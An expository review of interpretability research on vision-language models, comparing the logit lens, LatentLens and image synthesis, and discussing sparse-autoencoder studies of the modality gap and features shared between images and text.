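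The logit lens, which a blogger known as nostalgebraist introduced in 2020, instead uses the output embeddings, a second table with one vector per vocabulary entry. The model normally takes the inner product of each of these vectors with the vector from the last layer. The results are the logits, the scores that it converts into probabilities for the next word. The logit lens applies the same table to vectors from earlier layers, as if they came from the last one.

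LatentLens, Krojer and colleagues' method, compares a visual token with words in full sentences. The input vector for "clocks" is the same in every sentence, but after a few layers, the vector for "clocks" in "stone tower with gold clocks" also carries information about the tower and the gold, because attention has moved it there. To collect such vectors, the researchers ran 2.99 million short descriptions from Visual Genome, a dataset of annotated images, through each language model. They stored up to 20 vectors for each vocabulary entry at each of eight layers. LatentLens finds the stored vectors with the highest cosine similarity to the visual token, from any of those layers, and returns the descriptions they came from.

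The same paper's appendix shows randomly chosen tokens read with all three lenses. One comes from layer 16 of a model that joins CLIP to the language model OLMo.

| Lens | Reference vectors | Score | Some of the results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input embeddings | One per vocabulary entry, from the input table | Cosine similarity | "him", "men", "Boys" |
| Logit lens | One per vocabulary entry, from the output table | Inner product | "minority", "mostly", "oya" |
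| LatentLens | Words in sentences, from eight layers | Cosine similarity | "man with balding head standing near cart", "older man sitting on wooden bench" |

The input embeddings and LatentLens both suggest a man, and LatentLens adds an approximate age. Someone using only the logit lens would have called this token unreadable.

Vocabulary entries are also often fragments of words. LatentLens can join "b", "elf" and "ry" into "belfry" because it has the surrounding sentence, whereas the other two lenses return only the fragment. *Probing the "Conscious" Mind* (2026) makes a related criticism of the J-Lens, a recent gradient-based method that also ranks single vocabulary entries. A visual concept may have several names, and each name may take several entries, so the paper uses a set of directions to read each concept, covering its names and related terms.

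### Evidence that words appear late

The best-known logit-lens readings of images come from Neo, Ong and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Interpreting Visual Information Processing in Vision-Language Models*. They studied LLaVA 1.5, an open VLM that joins CLIP to a language model through an MLP. They used 170 photographs, each with an object about half as wide and a third as high as the picture, and checked whether the top vocabulary entry for each patch of the object was the name of the object's class. In the best layer for each photograph, an average of 23.7% of the object's patches matched. The best layer was, on average, layer 25.7 of 33. In a smaller model, Qwen2-VL-2B, 6.5% of patches matched, again in a late layer.

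These percentages are low partly because the test is strict. One patch gave "swe", the start of "sweater", and others gave "diam" and "cross" for the sweater's pattern. Such readings are more specific than a class name, but they count as wrong if the class is "person". But choosing the best layer separately for each photograph raises the average.

Neo and colleagues acknowledge that it is surprising that the logit lens works on images at all. The caption loss does not require the last layers to turn a patch into the word for what it shows. They suggest that the language model learned to move vectors towards vocabulary entries by predicting text, and that it does the same with visual tokens.

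*Encoded but Unused* (2026) later found the same progression in LLaVA. Visual tokens covering a plate are uninformative in the early layers and give "plate", "white" and "round" only from the middle layers on. The paper also notes that these readings depend only on the image. The question comes after the image, and attention only moves information forwards, so a visual token has the same vector whatever the user asks. A lens on visual tokens can therefore show what the model has extracted from a picture, but not which part of it a particular question made relevant.

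Even in late layers, the logit lens can miss information that is present. *When Language Overwrites Vision* (2026) reports that the lens mostly returned commas and words like "a" and "in" for patches in layers 26 to 28. Suppose, for example, that a clock-face token has a component of size 3 in the direction of the output vector for "clock", and one of size 4 in the direction for "a" that nearly all vectors in the layer share. The lens returns "a" because it has the higher score. Removing the shared component lowers that score to 0, so the lens returns "clock". When the researchers removed a shared text component of this kind, the readings changed to words such as "bench", "refrigerator" and "deck".

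Venhoff, Khakzar and colleagues (2025), in *How Visual Representations Map to Language Feature Space in Multimodal LLMs*, rejected the logit lens for early layers. The output table fits only the vectors near the end of the model, they argue, so the lens has a blind spot where images and text first meet. They joined CLIP to the language model Gemma 2 2B and trained only a linear projection, which left the language model's text features as they were. They then applied a published sparse autoencoder for each layer, trained on the language model alone, to the visual tokens of that layer. If V_i is the vector of visual token i and SAE(V_i) is the autoencoder's reconstruction of it, the average error in a layer with N visual tokens is

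E = (1/N) Σ_i ‖V_i − SAE(V_i)‖²

A low error means that text features can account for the visual tokens. Venhoff and colleagues also measured what share of the dictionary was active. For each image, they then took the three most active features, excluding those that respond to almost anything. GPT-4o judged whether any of these features' descriptions strongly matched something in the image. All three measures settled around layer 18 of 26. Venhoff and colleagues concluded that visual tokens are misaligned with text features in early layers and fully mapped onto them from the middle-to-late layers.

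Two quite different methods thus placed the connection late, which seemed to support the claim well. But neither method can detect a visual token in an early layer that resembles text from a later one, because the logit lens compares every layer with the output, and the autoencoders compare each layer only with text from the same layer.

### What LatentLens finds

Krojer and colleagues tested all three lenses on 15 models. They built nine by combining a vision encoder with a language model and training only the projection between them. The other six were finished VLMs from other developers. For each model they took 100 random image patches, applied the lenses at layers throughout the language model, and had GPT-5 judge the top five descriptions. Averaged over models and layers, GPT-5 accepted 68% of visual tokens with LatentLens, 32% with the input embeddings and 24% with the logit lens.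 The logit lens result is close to the 23.7% reported by Neo and colleagues only by coincidence, because they counted exact class names in the best layer, while Krojer and colleagues counted any acceptable word across all layers.

In the nine trained combinations, the older lenses gave very different results for different language models. With input embeddings, 34–62% of tokens passed in the OLMo-based models from the input layer on, but fewer than 20% passed in the Qwen2-based models. With the logit lens, fewer than 25% passed in the early layers of every model, and 60–80% passed in the late layers of the OLMo models. With LatentLens, 60–85% passed in every layer of almost every combination. The projected visual tokens in the Qwen2 models were readable when the comparison included words in context, although someone using only input embeddings would have concluded that they had little to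 do with words.

Adjusting the logit lens did not close the gap. The tuned lens learns a correction for each layer before it applies the output table. Krojer and colleagues trained one on visual tokens for four of the combinations. It raised the share of readable tokens from 7.1% to 8.9% in one combination and lowered it in the other three. The corrections are trained to match the final layer's prediction of the next word, which does not always describe the patch. The difference is clearest in pictures of printed text. In one such picture, the logit lens returned "potato" for a patch where LatentLens returned "couch", the word in the image.

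The finished models varied much more. LatentLens averaged 86% for Molmo-7B-D and 78% for Molmo-72B, and between 55% and 62% for Qwen2-VL-7B and LLaVA-1.5-7B. It reached only 33–35% for Qwen2.5-VL-32B and LLaVA-NeXT-34B, meaning that about two thirds of their visual tokens had no acceptable description among the top five. The six models averaged about 58%, ten points below the headline figure. Size alone can't explain the two low scores, because the largest model has one of the highest, and Krojer and colleagues leave the cause open.

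*Using OCR Heads to Verbalize Image Semantics* (2026) replicated LatentLens on four models, including two sizes of the newer Qwen3-VL. Its own "verbalization lens", based on the attention heads that read text in images, matched or outscored LatentLens on every model. LatentLens failed for a small share of tokens, mainly in the middle layers of Qwen3-VL-8B, returning blank spaces as nearest neighbours despite high cosine similarity.

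### Early visual tokens resemble mid-layer text

Because LatentLens searches several layers at once, it also indicates which layer's text representations a visual token resembles. In the model that joins SigLIP to OLMo, most of the nearest neighbours of visual tokens at the input came from layer 8, not from the earliest layers as Krojer and colleagues had expected. With SigLIP and Qwen2, the neighbours came from layer 16 regardless of the visual token's layer. All six finished models showed a similar jump, which the researchers call the Mid-Layer Leap.

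Their explanation is that visual tokens already carry context when they enter the language model. A word enters as a fixed vector from a table and gains context over the next several layers. A clock-face patch has already passed through a whole vision encoder, so its vector reflects the tower around it. It would therefore resemble the vector for "clocks" in a sentence about a tower more than the fixed vector for "clocks" from the table.

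Measurements of how much the vectors change support this account. In the models with a frozen language model, the cosine similarity between a word's vector and its input vector often dropped below 0.4 by layer 4. For visual tokens, it often stayed above 0.8 through the middle layers. The length of the visual tokens' vectors may contribute to this stability. They were often ten to a hundred times as long as those of words, and each layer adds an update to the existing vector, so an update of a given size changes the direction of a longer vector much less.

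This stability also matters for the claim that visual tokens are interpretable in all layers. If a vector's direction hardly changes between the input and layer 16, and the stored text vectors stay the same, the lens will return similar descriptions at each layer. Success in nine layers is then closer to one observation than to nine. In Qwen2-VL, whose developers also trained the language model on images, visual tokens changed a great deal, with similarity to the input falling from 0.96 to 0.10. LatentLens still worked on more than half of them.

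The leap could explain the late alignment that Venhoff and colleagues found. If visual tokens in layer 2 resemble text from layer 8 or 16, an autoencoder trained on text from layer 2 will reconstruct them poorly, which will look like misalignment. The error measure also depends on the length of the vectors. If a visual token were ten times as long as a typical word vector, the same relative error would give a squared error a hundred times as large. Krojer and colleagues did not examine Gemma 2, so neither explanation is certain, but both are reasons to doubt that a high error in early layers means a lack of shared content.

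*What Do Visual Tokens Really Encode?* (2026) raises the opposite problem for late layers. When the output table gives "clock" for a patch in layer 25, the word may come from the vision encoder and projection, or the language model may have added it along the way. The paper therefore compares visual tokens with the input embeddings. Using LatentLens at the input layer also avoids the problem, since the language model has not yet processed the image. With LatentLens, the judge accepted 71% of tokens in the first two layers of the model with OLMo and CLIP. After only 1,000 of the 12,000 training steps, it already accepted 67% in those layers, compared with 17% in the deeper layers. So the readable content seems to come from the encoder and projection, at least in these models.

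The layer where a concept first appears can depend on the lens, even in the same model. *Probing the "Conscious" Mind* reports that the R-Lens, a variant of the J-Lens that computes its coefficients differently, revealed some concepts in earlier layers than the original. A statement that image and text align "at layer 18" is therefore incomplete without the name of the method.

### Images synthesised from a word's vector

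In *Representations of Text and Images Align From Layer One*, Wybitul, Rando and colleagues (2026) worked in the opposite direction, taking the vector of a word and searching for an image that would produce a similar vector. Most of their experiments used Gemma 3 4B, a VLM whose language model has 34 layers.

To represent a word such as "Jupiter" at a given layer, they recorded its vector and subtracted the average vector of 100 other words. To represent an image, they subtracted the average patch vector of a plain grey picture from each patch vector p_i, then combined the results:

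rep(word) = v_word − v_average

rep(image) = Σ_i α_i (p_i − p_grey)

The weights α_i are larger for patches that already resemble the word and for patches near the centre. The subtractions remove the component shared by all words or by all patches, which would otherwise dominate the cosine similarity.

The researchers started with a grey picture and adjusted it over 600 steps to increase the cosine similarity between the two representations. Such a search can easily produce patterns that look like noise but happen to give the desired vector. To prevent this, they built the picture from components at many resolutions, from 8 × 8 to 448 × 448 pixels, and randomly shifted it and added noise at every step. GPT-5, which was not used in the search, then named what the picture showed in one word. If it answered "Jupiter", the vector of the written word contained enough information to lead to a picture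 of the planet.

The test covered just over 100 concepts at seven layers. GPT-5 received either an open question ("What is in the image if you had to guess?") or one that hinted at the category, such as "What animal is in the image?". The table gives approximate recognition rates for layers 1, 5 and 10.

| Category | With a category hint | Without a hint |
|---|---|---|
| Animals (10 concepts) | 40–50% | 45% in layers 1 and 5 |
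| Seasons (4) | 50–75% | Almost none |
| Activities (10) | 40–50% | 15% in layer 1, 30% in layer 10 |
| Emotions (5) | 30–60% | Almost none |
| Physical objects (10) | 25% | 25% in layers 1 and 5, 40% in layer 10 |
| Cities (5) | 25% | 15% in layers 5 and 10 |
| Famous people (10), nationalities (10), tasks for language models (5) | Near zero | Almost none |

The results for animals are the most convincing, because an open question allows thousands of answers and GPT-5 still named the right animal nearly half the time. The result for seasons is much weaker. Guessing among four seasons is right 25% of the time, and the result is based on only four concepts and disappears without the hint. Wybitul and colleagues argue that guessing is negligible for most categories and that the pictures show the right content too faintly for GPT-5 to identify it from an open question. They may be right, but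 a hint also lets GPT-5 choose the least bad answer. They could have tested this by checking how often GPT-5 says "lion" when the picture came from the word "dog".

The rates are also noisy. Objects in layer 10 were recognized more often without a hint than with one, and so were animals in the late layers (35–40% without, 15–25% with). A hint should not make recognition harder, so differences of this size between categories or layers deserve little weight.

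Some of the images contain writing instead of a depiction. Without a hint, the successes for objects and cities often came from images that spelled out a word. This is still a remarkable connection between image and text at layer 1, but it links "Paris" to the printed letters, not to the look of the city. Wybitul and colleagues did not count how many images contained writing.

In layers 15 and 20, recognition dropped sharply in nearly every category, and for animals it fell almost to zero. This may be because no suitable images exist, which would suggest that the middle layers of Gemma 3 represent images and words separately, or because the search failed to find them. Wybitul and colleagues stress that their method can demonstrate alignment but not its absence.

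A test with real photographs suggests that the search was at fault. The researchers compared the vectors for "apple" and "orange" with 100 photographs of each fruit and 100 images of white noise. Between roughly layers 15 and 22, the average patch vector of the noise was more similar to both words than that of the photographs of either fruit, so increasing the similarity in those layers would lead away from pictures of fruit. When the researchers used the best-matching patch of each image instead of the average, apples matched "apple" better than oranges did, and vice versa for "orange", even in those layers. Averaging had hidden information that was present in individual patches. When they repeated the animal experiment on InternVL 3 8B, a model from another developer, they found no such fall.

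The fruit photographs extend the finding to real images, though only for two concepts. In the early and late layers of Gemma 3, ordinary photographs of apples were more similar to "apple" than photographs of oranges were. A synthesised image shows that some picture can produce a vector similar to a word's, but that picture might be unlike anything a user would upload.

Wybitul and colleagues compared words and images within the same layer, as Venhoff and colleagues did and LatentLens does not, and still found a connection at layer 1. A likely reason is that they subtracted averages first. An autoencoder has to reconstruct the whole visual vector, including everything that separates images from text in general. Subtracting the averages removed much of that difference, and they measured only the direction that remained. An early visual token can therefore be unlike text overall and still differ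 from other visual tokens in a direction that matches its word.

### What a judge's approval is worth

The 68% figure depends on GPT-5's judgement as well as on the lens. GPT-5 received the full image with a red box around the token and its eight neighbours, a close-up of the box, and five words. One acceptable word was enough, and the instructions allowed matches as broad as "anything deemed semantically related to the region or the whole image context".

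In ten of the models, 65% of the accepted words named something visible in the box, 19% named a related idea and 16% named something elsewhere in the image. Krojer and colleagues do not report how many tokens would still pass if only words for something visible in the box counted. The most frequent words in the first two groups fit a large share of all photographs. In the first group they were colours, led by "black" and "white", and among the related ideas they were "foreground" and "background".

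To validate the judge, the researchers labelled 1,020 cases themselves, with an average of 1.8 people per case. The judge agreed with their majority in 84.4% of cases. Cohen's kappa corrects this figure for chance:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the observed agreement and p_e is the agreement expected if both sides gave their labels at random in the same proportions. The reported κ of 0.68 implies a p_e of about 0.51, so the judge achieved about two thirds of the possible improvement over chance. This agreement is substantial but leaves about 160 disagreements, and it shows only that GPT-5 applies the standard much as the researchers do. Both would accept "white" for a patch of cloud, whether or not the model had represented whiteness there.

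The comparison lacks a chance baseline, the share of tokens that would pass with descriptions unrelated to them. This share can be high because each token gets five attempts. If a random word had a 20% chance of fitting and the words were independent, the probability that at least one of five would fit would be 1 − 0.8⁵, or 67%, almost the reported average. If each word had a 2.5% chance, the probability would be 12%.

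The paper has no such baseline, but two of its additional experiments, both with OLMo and CLIP, give some idea of the range. After 100 training steps, when the projection had learned almost nothing, the judge accepted about 12% of tokens, which Krojer and colleagues call near-random. They also trained a projection only to answer whether an object was at the top or the bottom of an image. The judge accepted 38% of its tokens, mostly because of a few generic words such as "upper", "background" and "outside". The same two models scored 72% after training on captions, so chance does not account for the main result. Still, the second experiment suggests that the judge can accept more than a third of tokens even when the lens describes nothing specific.

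Research on text models gives further reasons to measure chance scores directly. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) found that SAE features from networks with random weights received automated scores similar to those from trained networks. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) found that the tuned lens gave higher interpretability scores than the logit lens even for randomly generated matrices, so simply comparing the two lenses' scores would have exaggerated the tuned lens's advantage.

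The comparison of 68% with 24% could have the same flaw. LatentLens draws on words from descriptions of images and completes any word fragments before the judge receives them. The logit lens draws on the whole vocabulary, including pieces of code and word fragments in many languages. A random description from LatentLens is therefore more likely to fit a photograph than a random one from the logit lens. Some of the advantage is real, since a readable description is useful to a person, but some may have nothing to do with the visual token.

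*Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2024) uses a suitable control, which shuffles the interpretations so that each feature gets another feature's. For LatentLens, the judge would get the five words from a patch in a different image. Comparing the three lenses on the nine trained combinations took 24,300 calls to GPT-5, and a shuffled control for LatentLens would need a third as many.

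The share of readable tokens is also a poor guide to how well a model describes an image. Llama 3 with DINOv2 had 77% readable tokens and a caption score of 4.5 out of 10, while Llama 3 with SigLIP had 62% and 7.0. The individual words are not very stable either. When the researchers retrained one projection with a different random seed, almost the same share of tokens was readable, but on average only half of the top five words were the same. The words are better understood as a rough indication of a token's content than as an exact description of it.

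Krojer and colleagues list among their limitations that they don't know whether the model uses that content. When a peer reviewer asked how anyone could know that the top five descriptions influence the model's behaviour, the published reply was "The short answer is: we don't." The team had tried comparing how captions changed when they removed either the most or the least readable visual tokens, but some of the language models behaved strangely, and the researchers considered the results too preliminary to publish. Neo and colleagues give an example of a reading that seems to have no effect. In a picture of apples, background patches were read as numbers that might have been a count of the fruit, but removing those tokens did not change the model's description.

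## Splitting representations into features shared by image and text

A lens gives one description to a whole vector, but the vector for a clock-face patch can represent a clock, pale stone and a position near the top of the picture at once. Researchers have to separate the "clock" part from the rest to find out whether images and text share it. They first looked for these parts in single neurons, and later in the features of sparse autoencoders (SAEs).

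*Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* (Goh, Cammarata and colleagues, 2021) described neurons in CLIP's image encoder that respond to a photograph of a person, a drawing of the same person and an image of the person's written name. The finding shows that one encoder can connect very different pictures of a person and can read, which also means that written words can confuse it. It does not test whether images and captions share features, because captions go through a separate text encoder with its own neurons, though it helped make features shared by images and text seem easy to find.

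In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained SAEs on the vectors that Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet computed for text. Some of the features, including one for the Golden Gate Bridge, also fired on pictures of the same thing, although the training data included no vectors from images. This is better evidence of sharing, but the examples were selected, so they do not establish how many features work this way. A dictionary learned from text also cannot contain features specific to images.

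Later studies trained dictionaries on both image and text representations and counted the shared features. Most used CLIP and similar two-encoder models, whose image and caption embeddings are further apart than the term "joint embedding" suggests.

### The modality gap

Liang, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Mind the Gap*, showed that image vectors and text vectors lie in two narrow cones separated by the modality gap. Papadimitriou, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting the Linear Structure of Vision-language Model Embedding Spaces*, found the same pattern in four models (CLIP, SigLIP, SigLIP2 and AIMv2). Vectors of the same modality were fairly similar to one another, while image and caption vectors were on average almost perpendicular.

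To see why the contrastive loss permits this, suppose we add one fixed vector, perpendicular to every caption embedding, to every image embedding. If we ignore the rescaling to unit length, the inner product between each image and each caption stays the same, so the captions keep the same ranking for each image.

If the gap were only a constant offset of this kind, it would be easy to remove. Write μ_I for the average image vector and μ_T for the average text vector. Liang and colleagues' repair moves both averages to their midpoint, which for an image vector x means

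x' = x − μ_I + (μ_I + μ_T)/2

Dhimoïla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Modal Redundancy and the Geometry of Vision–Language Embeddings*, found that this repair made retrieval worse and still left the images and captions clearly separated. The two modalities therefore differ by more than their averages. Images also vary in ways that captions do not, such as in cropping, and a dictionary has to represent that variation too.

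### One dictionary for two modalities

To train an SAE on a joint embedding, researchers mix image vectors and text vectors and use the same dictionary for both. For any vector x, the SAE computes the strengths of its features as

a(x) = TopK( W(x − b) + c )

where W, b and c are learned, and TopK keeps only the largest few strengths and sets the rest to zero. It then rebuilds the vector as the usual weighted sum of features, x̂ = b + Σ_k a_k(x) f_k. With image vectors x and text vectors y, training reduces

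L = average of ‖x − x̂‖² over images + average of ‖y − ŷ‖² over captions

This loss has no term linking an image to its caption, so shuffling the captions would not change it. If the same "clock" feature is used for both images and text, it is because sharing the feature helped reconstruct the vectors.

Papadimitriou and colleagues trained such dictionaries on 600,000 vectors from COCO. They gave each feature a modality score:

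score_k = (average strength on images) / (average strength on images + average strength on captions)

A feature that fires only on images scores 1, one that fires only on captions scores 0, and one that fires equally on both scores 0.5. In all four models, most features scored close to 0 or 1, including nearly all of the most active ones. For many concepts, the dictionaries therefore contained one feature for images and a separate one for captions, a pattern known as the modality split.

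Taken alone, this suggests that CLIP stores images and text separately, which is hard to square with its ability to match them. Papadimitriou and colleagues propose that pairs of features do the matching. They define a Bridge Score for every image feature i and text feature j:

B_ij = average over matching pairs of a_i(image) · a_j(caption) × cos(f_i, f_j)

Two features get a high score if they are often active for the same image-caption pair and point in similar directions. In an invented example, the strengths of the image feature for clocks and the text feature for clocks have an average product of 0.04, and the two features have a cosine similarity of 0.6, so their score is 0.04 × 0.6 = 0.024. The image feature for clocks and the text feature for towers might be active together more often, with an average product of 0.05, but with a cosine similarity of 0.1 they would score only 0.005.

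For features of unit length, the scores of all feature pairs add up to the average inner product between a rebuilt image and its rebuilt caption, leaving out the constant b. Each score therefore measures how much one feature pair contributes to the similarity of matching images and captions. But matching depends on the difference between right and wrong captions, and the score uses only right ones. Two features that are active for nearly every photograph and caption could score highly without helping CLIP choose between captions.

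### Features that carry the alignment

Dhimoïla and colleagues reached a different conclusion by changing how they trained the dictionary. They start from what they call the Iso-Energy assumption, that a truly shared concept is equally strong on average in both modalities:

average of a_k² over images = average of a_k² over captions

A feature that fired on clocks in images and on dogs in captions could satisfy this equation. In practice, they made the condition stricter by adding a small reward for cosine similarity between an image's feature strengths and its caption's. They trained dictionaries with and without this reward on a million vectors from each of six two-encoder models, including two sizes of CLIP.

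With the reward, most features were active for both modalities, and a few very strong ones were active for only one. The researchers then deleted every single-modality feature and rebuilt the vectors from the rest. The modality gap nearly disappeared. When they measured the distance from each image and each caption to its tenth-nearest image, the two distributions now overlapped. The measured loss of retrieval recall was at most 0.021 in five of the six models, but 0.125 in the smaller CLIP. "Without loss of performance" is therefore not quite right for that model, which is the one researchers in this area use most.

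The claim that shared features carry the entire alignment also needs qualification. The team divided the alignment due to shared features by the alignment due to single-modality features. Training with the reward raised this ratio 13-fold in the smaller CLIP, from 0.33 to 4.2, and 1.6- to 4-fold in the other models. In SigLIP2 it reached only 1.5, so by this measure shared features account for about 60% of the alignment. Removing the single-modality features from SigLIP2 still did no harm, perhaps because their contribution to alignment did not help to distinguish right captions from wrong ones.

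This deletion is useful in image search. A user might start from a photograph of a ruby and add the text "is not red but blue" to find a sapphire. Adding the whole text vector moves the query away from where images lie, because the vector includes features particular to text. Adding only the shared features of the text kept the queries closer to real images. On a measure of how far queries lay outside the image distribution, the score fell from 0.97 to 0.77 for the smaller CLIP and from 0.99 to 0.61 for SigLIP2.

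All these tests used vectors rebuilt by the SAE, which lost between 11% and 26% of the original vectors' variance. The tests also measured performance by matching images with text. That task doesn't depend on how a photograph was cropped, so deleting this information doesn't reduce performance, but a person who asked about the cropping would need it.

### One concept, two directions

A feature in a shared dictionary has a single direction, which both modalities must use. In *Same Concept, Different Directions*, Lee, Kwon and colleagues (2026) tested whether the models fit this constraint. They trained one SAE on image vectors and another on text vectors, so that neither modality influenced the other's features. They then looked for corresponding features by correlating how strongly features activated across matching images and captions.

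One image feature and one text feature both responded to baseball, with a correlation of 0.67. Their cosine distance (1 minus cosine similarity) was 0.42. A matched pair for "policeman" had a distance of 0.50. Across CLIP, MetaCLIP, OpenCLIP and SigLIP2, more strongly correlated features tended to be closer, but even pairs with correlations above 0.8 did not have distances near zero.

The size of this difference matters for monitoring a model. A cosine distance of 0.42 means a cosine similarity of 0.58, or an angle of about 55 degrees. Suppose an engineer builds a baseball detector from text by taking the inner product of each vector with the text feature's direction. The detector outputs 1 for a caption that contains only the text feature at strength 1, but 0.58 for an image that contains only the image feature at the same strength. If the engineer chose a threshold of 0.7 because it worked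 well on captions, the detector would miss this image. The image feature would need a strength of at least 0.7 / 0.58, or about 1.21, for the detector to respond.

Lowering the threshold for images to 0.5 would catch this one, but could cause more false alarms from other features that point partly in the same direction. Deleting the concept is harder, because removing the text direction from the image vector takes away only the component of 0.58 and leaves a remainder of length √(1 − 0.58²), or 0.81. Most of the baseball signal would remain, so an engineer who saw no change in the model's output might wrongly conclude that the concept played no part in it.

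Lee and colleagues suggest that rare concepts may be affected most. Contrastive training rewards similarity between matching pairs, and a concept contributes to that similarity in proportion to how often and how strongly it occurs. Training would then push common concepts to align more than rare ones. If so, a detector carried over from text would be least reliable for unusual objects, which are often the ones a safety check is meant to find.

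One weakness of this evidence is that it treats image and text features as the same concept when they fire on the same image-caption pairs, and such features may still have different meanings. The image feature could represent a whole baseball game, with grass and players, and the text feature the word "baseball", so we would expect their directions to differ. Lee and colleagues also prove that any modality gap implies a difference in direction for at least one concept, but the proof assumes that an image and its caption contain the same concepts at the same strengths. Real captions leave things out, which alone would make the image and caption vectors differ.

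### Why reconstruction splits a concept

If the directions do differ, a standard SAE has a good reason to store the concept twice. Take a single concept whose image direction is φ and whose text direction is ψ, both of length 1, with cosine similarity ρ. With two dictionary entries, one for φ and one for ψ, the SAE rebuilds both perfectly. With only one entry, the best choice is the direction halfway between them. Its cosine similarity to each is √((1 + ρ)/2), so the squared error for each modality is

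1 − (1 + ρ)/2 = (1 − ρ)/2

For the baseball pair this is 0.21, so forcing images and captions to share one entry would lose 21% of the squared length of the baseball component in each. A dictionary trained only to minimize reconstruction error will avoid this by using separate entries whenever it has room. Lee and colleagues prove this for dictionaries with at least two entries per concept, in the limit where concepts rarely occur together.

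A smaller dictionary does not solve the problem, because it has to merge some directions and tends to merge those that are close in angle, whatever they mean. The image direction for a clock face might be closer to the image direction for a plate than to the text direction for "clock", in which case the dictionary would merge the two image directions.

Researchers can instead add a reward for using the same entry. In a simplified version of the Iso-Energy reward, with weight λ, two separate entries give a total loss of 0. One shared entry gives an error of (1 − ρ)/2 for each modality and earns a reward of λ(1 + ρ)/2, for a total of

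(1 − ρ) − λ(1 + ρ)/2

Sharing is therefore the better solution only when λ exceeds 2(1 − ρ)/(1 + ρ), which is 0.53 for the baseball pair. The reward has no effect below that value, and the full penalty of 0.21 applies above it.

That drawback may be acceptable for a detector. The halfway direction has a cosine similarity of √0.79, or 0.89, with both originals, so a detector built on it would pass the 0.7 threshold for both captions and images, though it would describe each less exactly.

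This calculation also suggests how Dhimoïla and colleagues and Lee and colleagues can both be right. The image direction for baseball is 0.89 times the halfway direction plus 0.46 times a perpendicular direction, and the text direction is the same except that the perpendicular part is subtracted. One dictionary can describe the pair as two features 55 degrees apart. Another can describe it as one shared feature plus an image-only correction and a text-only correction, and deleting those corrections would close the gap.

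Which description is simpler depends on whether many concepts need the same correction. If the remainder for baseball is parallel to those for clocks and dogs, a few strong single-modality features can supply it for all of them, which is roughly what Dhimoïla and colleagues found. If each concept has its own remainder, separate features for images and text are simpler. Comparing the remainders of many matched pairs would show which is the case.

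### Remedies and their measured gains

Lee and colleagues propose keeping the two dictionaries separate and matching their features afterwards. They use the Hungarian algorithm, a standard method for assignment problems, to pair each image feature with one text feature in the way that maximizes the total correlation. The matching only renumbers the text features, so their directions don't change and reconstruction stays as good as before.

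They compared this with a shared dictionary and with two rewards for sharing, using CLIP vectors and the same total number of parameters. One reward was Iso-Energy, and the other was a group-sparse penalty proposed by Kaushik, Barch and Fanelli, which sums √(a_k(image)² + a_k(caption)²) over all features. The penalty is 1.41 if an image and its caption both use the same feature at strength 1, and 2 if they use different features at that strength. They tested the methods by comparing feature strengths, instead of the original vectors, to find the right caption or image on COCO and to classify photographs from ImageNet.

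| Dictionary | Reconstruction error on COCO | Right caption ranked first | Right image ranked first | ImageNet accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One shared | 0.090 | 6.1% | 3.4% | 15.7% |
| Shared, with Iso-Energy reward | 0.091 | 4.7% | 2.7% | 13.0% |
| Shared, with group-sparse penalty | 0.105 | 7.1% | 4.3% | 26.6% |
| Two separate, unmatched | 0.089 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.1% |
| Two separate, matched afterwards | 0.089 | 16.0% | 11.4% | 25.1% |

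Matching more than doubled the best retrieval scores, but the right caption still ranked first for fewer than one image in six. The zeros for unmatched dictionaries are not evidence about CLIP, because feature 50 in one dictionary has no relation to feature 50 in the other. The poor result for Iso-Energy does not contradict Dhimoïla and colleagues. They compared rebuilt vectors, where two features with similar directions still count as similar, whereas in this test they count only when both modalities use the same entry.

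Lee and colleagues also tested whether matched features could change what an image vector represents. For each of 80 object types, they found the text feature most specific to captions mentioning the object, then added the matching image feature to the vectors of images without the object. The altered vectors retrieved pictures of the object more successfully than vectors altered using the other methods. This supports the matching, since features chosen using only captions had the intended effect on image vectors.

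*SPARC* (Nasiri-Sarvi, Rivaz and Hosseini, 2025) uses a much stronger constraint. It gives each encoder its own dictionary but forces all encoders to use the same numbered features for the same item. It adds up each feature's strength across the encoders, keeps the k features with the highest totals and sets the rest to zero for every encoder. A second term in the loss penalizes errors in reconstructing one encoder's vectors from another's feature strengths. The main experiment combined CLIP's image encoder, CLIP's text encoder and the image-only encoder DINO.

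To measure whether a feature had the same meaning for two encoders, the researchers compared the labels of the 50 test items that activated it most in each. The overlap, on a scale from 0 to 1, averaged 0.80, compared with 0.26 when top features were selected separately for each encoder and 0.22 for an earlier method called USAE. But part of this gain follows from the design. A text feature can be active only for items where the combined total selects it, and the images contribute to that total, so the lists of top items would overlap somewhat even if the text encoder represented something else.

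A more independent test used the features to locate objects in COCO photographs from their names. For DINO, the overlap with the true object regions was 0.143 with the shared selection and 0.129 without it, a much smaller improvement than the one from 0.26 to 0.80. CLIP's ordinary similarity scored 0.157, but coming close to that is an achievement for DINO, which was trained without text. The shared selection also reduced the share of variance that the dictionary could rebuild from 0.73 to 0.66 for CLIP's images and from 0.87 to 0.73 for its captions, although it raised the share from 0.07 to 0.69 for DINO.

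A different problem arises when one feature fires on unrelated parts of an image. Liao, Yang and Wei (2026), in *When Structured Sparse Autoencoders Learn Consistent Concepts Across Modalities*, studied this in Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a generative model, where the SAE receives one vector per visual or text token. They divide each image into regions by grouping patches that are close together and attend to each other. One penalty discourages a feature from spreading over several regions. For a feature active at strength 1 on two patches, this penalty is (√2)², or 2, if the patches are in the same region and (1 + 1)², or 4, if they are in different regions. A second penalty encourages patches within a region to use the same few features.

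With these penalties, the features fit image regions better. At layer 15, the average overlap between a feature's active patches and its best-matching region rose from 0.516 to 0.594. To test whether each feature meant the same thing in images and text, the researchers had language models summarise what activated it in each modality and judge whether the two summaries agreed. The table gives percentages of the features that could be summarised, except in the "agree" columns, which cover only those active for both modalities. The "shared" columns are the product of the two rates.

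| Layer | Plain SAE: active for both | Agree | Shared | Structured SAE: active for both | Agree | Shared |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 77.2 | 29.4 | 22.7 | 72.1 | 33.7 | 24.3 |
| 10 | 77.0 | 32.7 | 25.2 | 48.2 | 36.6 | 17.6 |
| 15 | 68.1 | 32.2 | 21.9 | 40.4 | 34.8 | 14.1 |
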